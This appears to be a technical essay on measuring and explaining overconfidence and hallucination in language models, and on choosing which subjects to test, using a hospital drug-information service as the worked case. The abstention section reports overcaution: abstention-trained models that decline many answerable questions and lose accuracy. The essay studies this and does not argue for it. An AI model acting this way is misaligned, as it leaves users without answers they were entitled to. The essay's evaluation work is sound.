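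It starts with a yes-or-no task: deciding whether a statement is valid. Half the statements come from the training text and half are random, plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task, because it gives every statement a probability, and a tester can count a statement as "valid" if its probability is above a cut-off. A model that rarely produces falsehoods must give them low probabilities, so it would also do well at the task. It follows that a model that does badly at the task must produce falsehoods:

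$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{valid?}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of falsehoods in what the model writes, $\text{err}_{\text{valid?}}$ is its share of mistakes on the yes-or-no task, and $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. $\delta$ is the calibration error at the cut-off. Pretraining should make $\delta$ small, because otherwise the model could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

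For some facts, the yes-or-no task is hopeless. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never seen a person's birthday can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. To estimate how common such gaps are, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's: the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. They call this share the singleton rate, sr. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that birthday, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. For $N$ training examples, the exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

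$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Suppose a model's training text has 100 million statements in each of two subjects, and each statement gives a day of the year. With 364 wrong answers per question, the two middle terms come to about 2 percentage points. If $\delta$ is zero, the bounds are as follows.

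| Invented subject | Statements that are a fact's only mention | Singleton rate | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' birthdays | 5 million | 5% | 3% |
| Dates of district court rulings | 30 million | 30% | 28% |

The same model must make far more errors about the rulings. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, noted that an earlier version of this bound could help explain why models invent some types of fact more often than others. The bound assumes that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it, so a lawyer who asks mainly about obscure rulings would see more errors.

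The theorem is of little use for multiple-choice tests, which provide much of the evidence on differences between subjects. With three wrong options per question, the second term alone is 0.67, so the bound is negative unless more than two thirds of the statements are singletons.

More importantly, this explanation predicts errors, which a model can make without being overconfident. A calibrated base model guessing a birthday it had not seen in training would give each date a probability of about 1/365, and anyone who could see that number would know the answer was a guess. Rare facts lead to overconfidence only if this low probability is lost later, in further training or when the model puts its confidence into words. Kalai and colleagues reprint an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less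 so afterwards. They also stress that only base models are bound to hallucinate, since an assistant could decline whenever it lacked the answer. So the explanation predicts overconfidence in subjects full of rarely mentioned facts, but only for models that answer as confidently there as elsewhere.

### Familiar names and unknown details

To decline at the right moments, a model needs some sign that it lacks the fact. Ferrando et al. (2024) found a cruder sign inside models, which is whether the name in the question is familiar. Some internal patterns distinguish athletes or films a model recognises from those it doesn't. By manipulating these patterns, the researchers could make the model refuse questions about people it knew.

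Recognising a name and recalling facts about it seem to be separate processes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes an earlier case study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that pointed to this. In that model, a "can't answer" signal was on by default, and recognising a name suppressed it. The model answered when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially switched on the recognition signal for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport.

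This arrangement can fail when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested detail. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. The recognition signals were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model declined to answer. Recognizing Karpathy's name had apparently been enough to make it answer. This is only one example, and the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism, since they often had to push the signals far beyond their normal strength to change the answers.

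*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a 2026 paper on a family of Polish models, also separates familiarity from knowledge. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had an internal signal for familiar names, which worked for cities, writers and musicians as well as athletes. But that model was far from answering reliably about familiar people, and reliability rose steeply with size up to 11 billion parameters. The signal also had almost no effect on behaviour. The models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about athletes, some of whom did not exist. Google's Gemma 4 12B did much better with the same prompts. It was asked about each athlete five times, and it refused every time for 24 of the 42 invented athletes and 7 of the 42 known ones.

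Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, offer a reason why a model might not act on information about whether it can answer a question. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before each model began to write, they compared its score for the likeliest first word of an answer with its score for the likeliest first word of an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, the difference correctly predicted whether the model would answer. It was usually lower for unanswerable questions, but still favoured answering 27% of them. Parts of the network that favour answering acted early, while parts that favour abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. A small classifier that read the activity of these parts made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, so the models had information that they weren't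 using.

In these models, abstention looks like a late correction, but in Claude 3.5 Haiku it looked like the default. The difference may come from training. Either way, if the signal to abstain is too weak, a model will answer even when it doesn't know the answer.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) reports that two recent commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, also claimed to recognise 14–20% of invented names. In a multiple-choice study, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 however famous the chosen name was, while accuracy fell from 45% when models chose the least popular names to 3% when they chose the most popular. That 3% is well below chance, which suggests that the famous names were mostly wrong options. Famous names are surely less misleading in ordinary questions, but the models' confidence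 hardly reflected the drop in accuracy.

If familiarity is the cause, overconfidence should be worst on questions that pair a well-known name with a little-known detail, such as a common drug's effects in a rare disease. A model might be less overconfident about an obscure drug, because the unfamiliar name would prompt it to decline. If the rarity of the facts were the only cause, both questions would be hard. A tester could separate the two explanations by keeping the details equally rare and varying only how famous the names are. These studies did not compare professional subjects in this way.

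### Rewards for guessing

Developers could train assistants to decline to answer when they don't know, but the usual scoring method discourages it. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

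The same thing happens when such scores serve as rewards in training. A common form of reinforcement learning compares several answers to the same question and makes the better-scoring ones more likely. *TruthRL* (2025) describes how, if an abstention and a false answer both receive −1, training gives the model no reason to prefer the abstention. Raising the abstention's reward to 0 gives the model a reason to prefer it. In the paper's experiments, rewarding only right answers quickly reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a three-level reward (1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a false answer) preserved some of it. *KARL* (2026) found that with these fixed rewards, a model could instead start abstaining so much early in training that it stopped learning.

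These incentives explain why models guess, but not why they guess more in some subjects than in others. They could explain that difference only if developers rewarded abstention in some subjects and the training did not generalize to the rest.

### Whether training carries over to other subjects

Confidence training carries over to new subjects, but with less effect. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia. On new mathematics questions, GPT-4.1-mini's confidence AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the gains did not come from knowing more. The models improved less on medical and legal questions, which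 the training had not covered. But in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026), training on whether answers were right gave better confidence estimates than other methods on trivia but not on biomedical questions.

What do models learn from such training? Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. They kept some topics out of the training. On questions close to the training topics, the predictions tracked accuracy. Further away, they tracked how consistent the model's answers were:

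$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its consistency is 0.88 but its chance of being right is 0.01. A confidence score based on consistency would therefore be far too high.

This happened even between topics in medicine. After Qwen3.5 9B was trained on some medical topics, its predictions on others had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. It greatly overestimated its accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. In arithmetic, where the training and test topics were more alike, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. All ten models were fairly small and answered without writing out their reasoning. Still, the result suggests that confidence training on general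 questions will help least in subjects where a model has learned something false, such as an outdated treatment guideline, and repeats it consistently.

Training a model's self-knowledge can improve how well it judges its knowledge of facts it learned separately. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, taught a small Qwen model a set of fictional facts, then trained its self-knowledge only on trivia. On a discrimination scale where 0 means none and 1 is moderate, the model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.65 on the fictional facts and from 0.20 to 0.93 on trivia. The model could not have used general familiarity with the fictional facts, because the events were invented. But both sets of questions asked for short, recalled answers, so the result shows transfer to new facts more than to a new kind of subject.

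Results for abstention are mixed. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models to abstain on questions about time and found that the ability was hard to transfer to other tasks. Learning from examples helped a little, while reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. *Abstain-R1* (2026) reports better abstention in most of its eight domains, with the largest gains in mathematics, which overlapped most with the training. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports that training on a single mathematics problem with a missing premise was enough to change when a reasoning model abstains. The model attempted the problem 32 times in each of ten training steps.

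Such a small lesson can't have taught a model the limits of its knowledge in every subject. It may only have made the model more likely to abstain. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested models trained for abstention, including Abstain-R1, in a setting that differed from their training. One of them, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% before its abstention training. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on them fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The other models also abstained correctly more often but attempted fewer answers. To judge whether self-knowledge has carried over to a new subject, a tester therefore has to check how many answerable questions the model now declines, as well as whether it abstains more often.

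### Recalled facts and worked-out answers

A model may also be worse at judging an answer that it has to work out, because each step can look plausible while the conclusion is wrong. Cacioli offered this only as a hypothesis for why models did worse on formal reasoning than on applied subjects in the Atlas.

If a solution has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole solution has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. If a model's confidence reflected how sound a typical step looked, it would be 95%, which is 35 points too high. Overconfidence would then grow with the number of steps, so tax calculations would be riskier than tax definitions.

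Some indirect evidence suggests that judging recall and judging reasoning are different skills. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026), confidence signals transferred inconsistently between factual recall, logic and mathematics. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that a method for correcting the confidence of AI agents transferred best between tasks that needed similar kinds of thinking. But *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence learned on mathematical reasoning carried over to factual questions. Writing out steps can also prevent errors as well as hide them. Kalai and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, while DeepSeek-V3, which answers directly, got the count wrong in ten trials.

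Even among recalled facts, how well a model judges its knowledge depends on the kind of fact. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four open models 200 questions for each of 15 kinds of fact. The questions were about made-up people, places and things, so the right response was always to decline. The models invented answers more often for some kinds of fact, such as the country a landmark is in, than for others, such as a company's chief executive.

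Lu and colleagues could partly predict which kinds of fact a model would invent answers for. For each kind, they measured how well a single linear formula could turn the model's internal representation of a subject (a landmark, say) into that of the answer (its country). The better the formula worked, the more often the model invented an answer, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. Such a shortcut may let the model produce a plausible country for any landmark, real or not. When the subjects were real, the models were also more accurate on these kinds of fact, among the questions they answered. A model could therefore have high accuracy in a field that mostly asks for such facts and still confidently invent many answers at the edge of its knowledge. The evidence is correlational, and they could not rule out that these kinds of fact have fewer plausible answers.

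### Difficulty as a rival explanation

These causes could matter less than they seem if overconfidence depends mostly on how hard the questions are. Michael and colleagues found that their 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Almost all the models were underconfident on school science and reading questions, which were easy for them. They were overconfident on logic questions from the US law school entrance exam, where they got only 58.6% right.

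But logic and reading differ in more than difficulty. The researchers created LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability that the guess falls within each margin. Widening the margin makes the task easier without changing the subject.

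When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The same models were therefore overconfident by 25 points in the first case and underconfident by 12 in the second, although the subject hadn't changed. Between these two averages, confidence rose by about 0.56 points for each point of accuracy. At that rate, two subjects whose accuracy differed by 30 points would differ in overconfidence by about 13 points, even if the model judged itself equally well in both.

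Michael and colleagues think overconfidence probably rises with difficulty because confidence is a noisy sign of accuracy and so responds too little to difficulty. They measured this rise on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 is the score a model would get if its confidence ignored difficulty. The five models that reason before answering averaged 0.17, and the six others averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, an old model, scored 0.996, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.053. Current reasoning models may do as well or better, but LifeEval suits them unusually well. Each question states the margin, which indicates how hard it is, whereas a question about an obscure court ruling gives no such indication. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

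Difficulty explains differences in overconfidence and ECE well, including those between medical specialties and between common and rare programming languages. It explains differences in AUROC less well, since the applied subjects in the Atlas had the highest AUROC despite being the hardest.

To separate the effect of subject from that of difficulty, a tester can compare questions from different subjects that are equally hard for the model. In an invented example, a model behaves identically in history and tax law, but the tax test has more hard questions.

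| | Accuracy | Confidence | History questions | Tax questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 90% | 85% | 80 | 20 |
| Hard questions | 50% | 70% | 20 | 80 |
| All history questions | 82% | 82% | 100 | – |
| All tax questions | 58% | 73% | – | 100 |

On average, the model looks perfectly calibrated in history and overconfident by 15 points in tax law. But at each level of difficulty, the gap between its confidence and accuracy is the same in both subjects. If its confidence had been 80% on hard tax questions and 70% on hard history questions, with the same accuracy on both, difficulty could not explain that 10-point difference.

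A separate run of the same model, or the accuracy of several other models, would give a fairer measure of a question's difficulty than the model's answer in the test itself. If the tester sorted questions by whether that answer was right, all the model's lucky guesses would land among the easy questions. A question that is hard for other models may be easy for the one being tested, so the tester should also check that the tested model's accuracy is similar in the matched groups.

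A subject may be hard because its facts are rare or its answers take many steps, and matching questions by difficulty also removes the part of the subject's effect that comes from those causes. If the gap in overconfidence between history and tax law disappears after matching, that would show only that the model is no more overconfident in tax law than on equally hard questions in history. Rare facts could still be the reason the tax questions were hard.

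## Choosing which subjects to test separately

A tester has more reason to suspect subjects that involve rare facts, familiar names or long chains of reasoning, but still has to turn those suspicions into a list of subjects before writing any questions. Most of the list can come from knowing who will use the model and what they will ask. Some failures don't fit any category a tester would think of, and finding them takes other methods and much more data.

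### Starting from the questions people ask

The best starting point is a log of real questions. If people already use the model, the tester can use its log. Otherwise, the tester can use the records of the service the model will assist or replace, or ask future users to write down their questions for a few weeks.

Similar services can receive quite different questions, so the log should come from the place where the model will work. Heck, Stichtenoth and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical‐Pharmacological Drug Information Center of Hannover Medical School*, analysed 438 questions sent to a German university hospital's advice service on medicines between April 2022 and December 2024. Doctors sent 96% of them. The most common topic was whether a drug suited a condition or patient (46% of questions), while only 23% involved dosing. Hou, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Questions Frequently Asked of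 Healthcare Professionals*, studied 8,558 questions at a medical centre in Taiwan, most of them from pharmacists and nurses. Dosage was the most common topic there.

A log of questions to human experts shows what form the questions take. In Hannover, 85% concerned a particular patient, so a test made of textbook facts would resemble only a small part of what the experts were asked. Such a log is an imperfect guide to what people will ask a chatbot, since they may bring it simpler questions or use it when no expert is on duty.

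### Dividing the log

Dividing the log by field first makes sense, because the field usually determines who relies on the answers and who is qualified to grade them. Further divisions can follow the likely causes of overconfidence. A law firm might separate its own country's law from foreign law, and district court rulings from Supreme Court ones, since older models did worse on the lower courts. Facts that changed after the model's training data ended, such as this year's tax thresholds, deserve their own questions, because the model may have learned the old answers thoroughly.

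In medicine, the patient group can matter as much as the drug. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested several models on questions about HIV medicines. The models did best on how to take a drug and worst on its use in special groups of patients. This is a reason to test questions about those patients separately, but it is not evidence about self-knowledge, because the study rated the models' answers and not their confidence.

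A model's confidence can be less accurate in some languages than in others. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested open models from eight families on translated versions of the same multiple-choice questions. LLaMA3 had an ECE of 0.046 in English, 0.258 in German, and 0.231 on average across 14 languages other than English. It was underconfident outside English, while another model, Aya, was overconfident in every language, so a correction designed for one model could make another worse. The gap was small for Qwen3 (0.121 in English and 0.137 elsewhere), whose training covered 119 languages. Current commercial models may resemble Qwen3 more than LLaMA3, but a German hospital should still write its test questions in German.

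Nobody can test every combination of these features. Splitting six fields in two by rarity, recency, jurisdiction, patient group and language would produce 6 × 2⁵ = 192 subjects. It is more practical to divide each field by the one or two features that matter most there and record the others as tags on the questions.

A small category can still deserve its own test. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' list for hospitals, *High-Alert Medications in Acute Care Settings* (2024), mistakes with "high-alert" medicines may be no more common than with other drugs, but they do far more harm. *Impact of pharmaceutical validation on prescribing errors* gives opioids and potassium replacement as examples of high-risk medicines, and counts very young and very old patients as another source of risk. *Medical error in neonatal units* reports that medication errors that could do significant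 harm are three times more likely in neonatal units than on adult wards. These sources show where a confident wrong answer would do the most harm, but they can't show where a model is weak because they describe mistakes by hospital staff.

Sampling questions in proportion to traffic will miss such categories. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, tested GPT-3.5, since superseded, on 70 consecutive questions to the Hannover service. Only one concerned pregnancy or breastfeeding, and two concerned pharmacogenetics, the effect of a patient's genes on how drugs work. In the full log, about 6% of questions were about pregnancy or breastfeeding. At that rate, collecting 50 would take about 800 consecutive questions, nearly twice what the service received in 33 months. The tester should therefore set the number of questions for each subject directly and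 use the log's proportions only to calculate overall figures.

### A hospital drug-information service in eight subjects

In the Hannover log, for example, Heck and colleagues used ten categories and let a question belong to several. The 438 questions had 1,040 labels, about 2.4 each, so a tester who used the categories unchanged would put the same question in several subjects.

Nilsson, Kindblom and Izsak (2024) had the same problem with a similar log in *Analysis of queries to a Swedish drug information centre*. They filed a question under a special group of patients if it concerned one, and otherwise under its main type. The division below extends their rule by also giving priority to dangerous medicines and one rare speciality. Each question goes into the first row that fits it.

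| Subject | Questions in the log with a matching label | Main reason to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy and breastfeeding | 27 | Serious harm, and little evidence on many drugs |
| Newborns and children | No label (paediatricians sent 13) | Serious harm, and doses that depend on weight |
| Doses of high-alert medicines | No label | Serious harm |
| Pharmacogenetics | 21 | Rare, specialised facts |
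| Dose adjustment and drug-level monitoring | 101 and 52 | Answers often need calculation |
| Interactions between drugs | 182 and 176 | Common, and many pairs of drugs are rare |
| Adverse reactions | 186 | Common |
| Choice of drug and contraindications | 202 | The most common label |

A row with two figures combines two of the hospital's categories, which overlap. One doctor asked whether a pregnant woman with sickle cell anaemia, who refused blood transfusions, could take voxelotor or erythropoietin. That question is partly about contraindications, but it goes under pregnancy. Another doctor asked whether the stomach medicine pantoprazole would interfere with two leukaemia drugs. That question goes under interactions. A question about an opioid dose for a newborn would go under newborns, tagged to show that it also involves a high-alert medicine.

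Other divisions would be just as defensible. The log has 40 questions about drug treatment in old age, nearly twice as many as about pharmacogenetics, yet this division treats old age only as a tag. A hospital with many elderly patients could make old age a subject and pharmacogenetics a tag, or make room for old age by folding pharmacogenetics into dose adjustment. Someone would also have to read the 53 questions labelled "other", file those that fit a subject, and list the rest as untested. The list also needs revising from time to time, because the mix of questions can change. Heck and colleagues found that questions about pregnancy and old age had become more common since their previous analysis.

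### How finely to divide

A broad subject can hide a weakness, but splitting it up may leave too few questions in each part to measure anything. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of a mathematics benchmark's questions on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that used trigonometry to analyse shapes. They argue that any single level of detail will be too broad to diagnose some weaknesses and too narrow to describe others usefully.

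Familiar labels are also a weaker guide than they seem. If the subjects in the Atlas's applied and professional group, for example, all drew on the same ability, a model whose confidence was unusually informative in one of them should tend to have informative confidence in the others. Cacioli tested this by correlating the AUROCs of pairs of subjects across the models. The mean correlation was 0.173 both for pairs in the same group and for pairs in different groups, so by this test, subjects in the same group have no more in common than subjects in different groups.

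However, the test was weak. Its 1,500 questions included only about 27 per subject, and a typical model got just two or three of those wrong. An AUROC based on so few errors is mostly noise, which pushes both correlations towards zero and could hide a real difference. So Cacioli's result doesn't prove that law and accounting are unrelated, only that a tester who has measured one has no evidence about the other.

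Dividing by topic may not help at all if the errors depend on something else. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) first corrected the confidence scores of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, topic by topic. The scores then looked sound for new computer-security answers with a confidence of 70–80%.

| Computer-security answers at 70–80% confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy |
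|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| Reasoning considered several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning did not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

The accuracy figures imply that about 39% of these answers came from reasoning that weighed several possibilities. The model's confidence in those answers was 26 points too high. Splitting computer security into networks and software might not have removed either error, because both varied with how the model had reasoned rather than with the question's topic.

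Fedorova and colleagues distinguish groups that are "externally important", where calibration is itself a requirement, from groups that are useful only because they help predict errors. Pregnancy is externally important for a hospital, so it belongs on the hospital's list even if the model is as well calibrated on it as on other subjects. Hesitant reasoning doesn't need to be a subject, but where the model shows its reasoning, it is worth tagging the answers in which that reasoning is hesitant. Because multicalibration allows groups to overlap, the same answer can count towards both pregnancy and hesitant reasoning.

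It is reasonable to split a subject in two if different results for the two parts would lead to different decisions. A hospital that would switch the model off for pregnancy questions but keep it for drug interactions needs a separate result for each. If it would make the same decision about kidney and liver questions whatever the results, it can test them as one subject and tag each question. The number of questions the tester can run limits how many subjects can be tested separately.

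### Including questions the model cannot answer

Every subject needs questions that the model will miss, because confidence AUROC and the hallucination rate are undefined for a model with a perfect score. Easy questions can also make a model seem less overconfident, since Michael and colleagues found a link between difficulty and overconfidence. Testing a subject with only easy questions would therefore reveal little about the cases where users most need a warning.

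Some of these questions should be hard but have a known answer, such as one about a rare interaction. Others should have no answer, because nobody has done the research or the question leaves out something essential. It helps to score the two kinds separately, because a model can rank its answers to hard questions well and still fail to notice that a question is unanswerable, as GPT-5.5 often did on the medical benchmark MetaMedQA.

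Unanswerable questions are a normal part of professional work. Nilsson and colleagues studied 209 detailed answers that the Swedish service had given to hospital and clinic staff in 2022. For 49 of them, or 23%, the medical literature lacked adequate evidence, and in 38 cases the service could not give clear advice. One doctor asked how the drug baricitinib affects male fertility, which no study had examined.

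| Type of question | Answers studied | Lacking adequate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse effects | 78 | 18 (23%) |
| Interactions | 48 | 7 (15%) |
| Evidence for a treatment | 46 | 15 (33%) |
| Pregnancy and breastfeeding | 16 | 4 (25%) |

The study covered only questions that needed a full literature review and left out unapproved uses of drugs. Its 49 questions make up about 8% of the 618 that the service received that year, so the share of unanswerable questions in ordinary traffic may be well below a quarter. A service's past replies are a good source of unanswerable questions because an expert has already searched for the answers. Someone must check the questions again before the test, in case a newer study answers them.

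The tester should not choose hard questions by running the model and keeping those it gets wrong. Matta and colleagues showed that even a perfectly calibrated model fails on a set chosen that way. Experts or other models can judge difficulty instead.

### Fixing the list before seeing results

A tester who divides the results in enough ways will find a subject that looks bad by chance. The same problem occurs in medical trials. The ISIS-2 trial gave aspirin or a placebo to more than 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks, and aspirin reduced deaths in the first month by 23%. To show how unreliable subgroups can be, the researchers then divided the patients by star sign. Peto (2011) reports in *Current misconception 3* that aspirin appeared useless for people born under Libra or Gemini, of whom 150 died with aspirin and 147 without it.

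A benchmark can easily produce a false alarm in the same way. Suppose a model is equally good in every subject, and the tester checks each subject separately, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. With eight subjects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. With 56 subjects, as in the Atlas, it would be 94%.

Writing down the list of subjects before running the model doesn't remove this risk, but it fixes the number of comparisons, so the tester can allow for them. It also prevents anyone from hiding a failure afterwards by merging a bad subject with a good one. The written plan should also include the rule for assigning questions to subjects, since moving a few awkward questions from pregnancy to contraindications could hide a failure too.

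Peto goes further. He would take a subgroup result more seriously only if researchers had planned that one comparison and predicted its direction, and he would usually trust the overall result more than any subgroup's. This is good advice about aspirin and star signs, where there is no reason to expect a difference, but it would be dangerous for a model's confidence, because there are good reasons to expect subjects to differ. Testers can still use predictions, though. If the plan names pregnancy as the likely weak point and the model then does worst there, that is stronger evidence than the same result in a subject nobody had suspected.

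### Finding failures that nobody listed

Testing a fixed list of subjects can't reveal a weakness that spans them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar developed a method to search for such weaknesses using only the questions, the model's confidence in each answer, and whether the answer was right.

The method starts by calculating a residual for each answer:

$$r_i = y_i - f_i$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $f_i$ is the model's confidence. At 80% confidence, a right answer has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.8. A single residual is weak evidence of miscalibration, since even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on a fifth of its 80% answers. If the residuals of many similar questions average well below zero, the model is overconfident on that kind of question, and if they average well above zero, it is underconfident.

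"Similar" needs a definition, so the method builds a map of the questions. It takes the model's internal state after reading each question, and a small neural network, $\phi$, converts that state into a position on the map. The estimated error at a question $x$ is then a weighted average of the residuals around it:

$$\hat{\delta}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_i\, r_i}{\sum_i K_i}, \qquad K_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

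Statisticians call this kernel smoothing. The weight $K_i$ is close to 1 for near neighbours and falls towards zero with distance, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Suppose a question has four neighbours, all answered with 80% confidence. Two wrong answers lie at a distance of 0.5σ, and two right ones lie at σ and 2σ. Their weights are 0.78, 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so the wrong answers count most and the method estimates strong overconfidence around this question, at −0.60. An unweighted average would be −0.30.

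The network has to learn a map that separates overconfident questions from underconfident ones, because otherwise their residuals cancel. It does this by maximizing a score, the average of $\hat{\delta}^2$. In the earlier drug-dosing example, the residuals averaged +0.04 for general questions and −0.36 for dosing. If the map mixes the two kinds evenly, every local average is near zero, and so is the score. If it separates them, the score is 0.0144, which equals the grouping loss in that example.

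The network could cheat by placing every question far from all the others. Each estimate would then equal that question's own residual, and the score in the dosing example would jump to 0.16, which is just the Brier score. Such a map would only memorise which answers were wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore add a penalty for isolated points, and the network minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{\delta}(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \bigl[\max(0,\ 20 - m_i)\bigr]^2$$

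where $m_i$ is the total weight of the questions around question $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A point avoids the penalty if it has the equivalent of at least 20 very close neighbours.

The researchers trained the map on 80% of the data, used another 10% to choose $\sigma$ and $\lambda$, and tested on the last 10%. They kept the settings whose estimates most improved the confidence scores. The method gives each test question an estimate based only on training questions, and assigns it to an overconfident region if the estimate is below −0.05 or an underconfident one if it is above 0.05. The test answers therefore don't affect which region a question goes into. The researchers then measured the actual calibration error in each region with a version of ECE that doesn't need bins.

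### What the search found

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tried the method on invented data, where they knew the true chance of success at each point. They generated 10,000 points in three clusters and made the confidence too high in one, too low in another and correct in the third. Where confidence was 50%, the true chance of success was 27% in the overconfident cluster and 73% in the underconfident one. Overall calibration still looked nearly perfect. Without being given the clusters, the method estimated the error at each point, and its estimates correlated at 0.95 with the true errors. This test was easy because the data had only two dimensions and three distinct clusters. In a harder version, where the error rose and fell in waves across the data, the method did worse when the waves were both weak and closely spaced.

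In the main study, 18 of the 48 pairs of model and dataset had a region whose calibration error was at least 0.06 above the overall error. The average size of that region, given earlier as 41% of the test questions, is uncertain. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state 41% in their text, but their own results for the 18 pairs average about 26%, and a separate summary of the same pairs gives a median of 50%. These figures suggest that hidden regions are often large, but their size varies widely. For one small Gemma model, the region held 0.7% of the test set, which would be about eight questions. The worse region could also be the underconfident one, so these figures don't measure how many questions had dangerously high confidence.

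A method that searches for bad regions may find some in noise, as happened with the star signs. To check this, the researchers shuffled the records of which training answers were right and repeated the whole search 20 times for each of six pairs. For Qwen3-8B on one dataset, the shuffled data produced an average gap of 0.063, slightly above the 0.06 cutoff used to count the 18 pairs, but the real gap was 0.135. In the other five pairs, the shuffled gaps were 0.04 or less, each smaller than the real gap. Runs with different random starting points also produced similar maps. Hidden regions are therefore probably real in most of the pairs with large gaps, though some gaps just above 0.06 could be noise.

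The regions often cut across ordinary subjects. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar coloured one map by the subject labels of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, each region contained several subjects. Testing more subjects separately might therefore never have exposed those errors.

This evidence comes only from base models with at most 14 billion parameters. The method handles only answers that are simply right or wrong, so it can't yet deal with long answers that are partly correct. In one of the four datasets, which supplied seven of the 18 pairs, models predicted which of two replies a person had preferred, and errors on that task may be weak evidence about factual knowledge. The method also doesn't name a miscalibrated region or explain why it is miscalibrated.

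The method is harder still to use on a commercial model, because it needs the model's internal state, which developers of closed models don't provide. A tester could try building the map from another model's representation of the questions, but the study didn't test that. The smallest dataset in the study had about 12,000 examples, far more than most hospitals or law firms could grade. For now the method suits developers, and organisations that run an open model and have a large collection of graded answers.

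### Simpler ways to search

EvalTree, a method by Zeng and colleagues, doesn't need access to the tested model's internals. A language model writes a short description of the skill that each question requires. A clustering program then divides the descriptions into smaller and smaller groups, forming a tree that runs from the whole benchmark down to single questions, and a language model names each group. At each level, EvalTree tests whether the tested model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group as weak only if its larger subgroups are also weak, so poor results in abstract algebra alone don't cause it to report all of algebra as weak.

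EvalTree's groups have readable names, which makes them easier to act on than regions on a learned map. But EvalTree identifies groups with low accuracy, and a model's confidence can be correctly low on those questions. To test self-knowledge, a tester would have to search for a large gap between confidence and accuracy instead, which Zeng and colleagues didn't try. Grouping questions by skill may also miss errors that cut across skills. And EvalTree doesn't correct for the number of groups it tests, so some of the weaknesses it reports will be due to chance.

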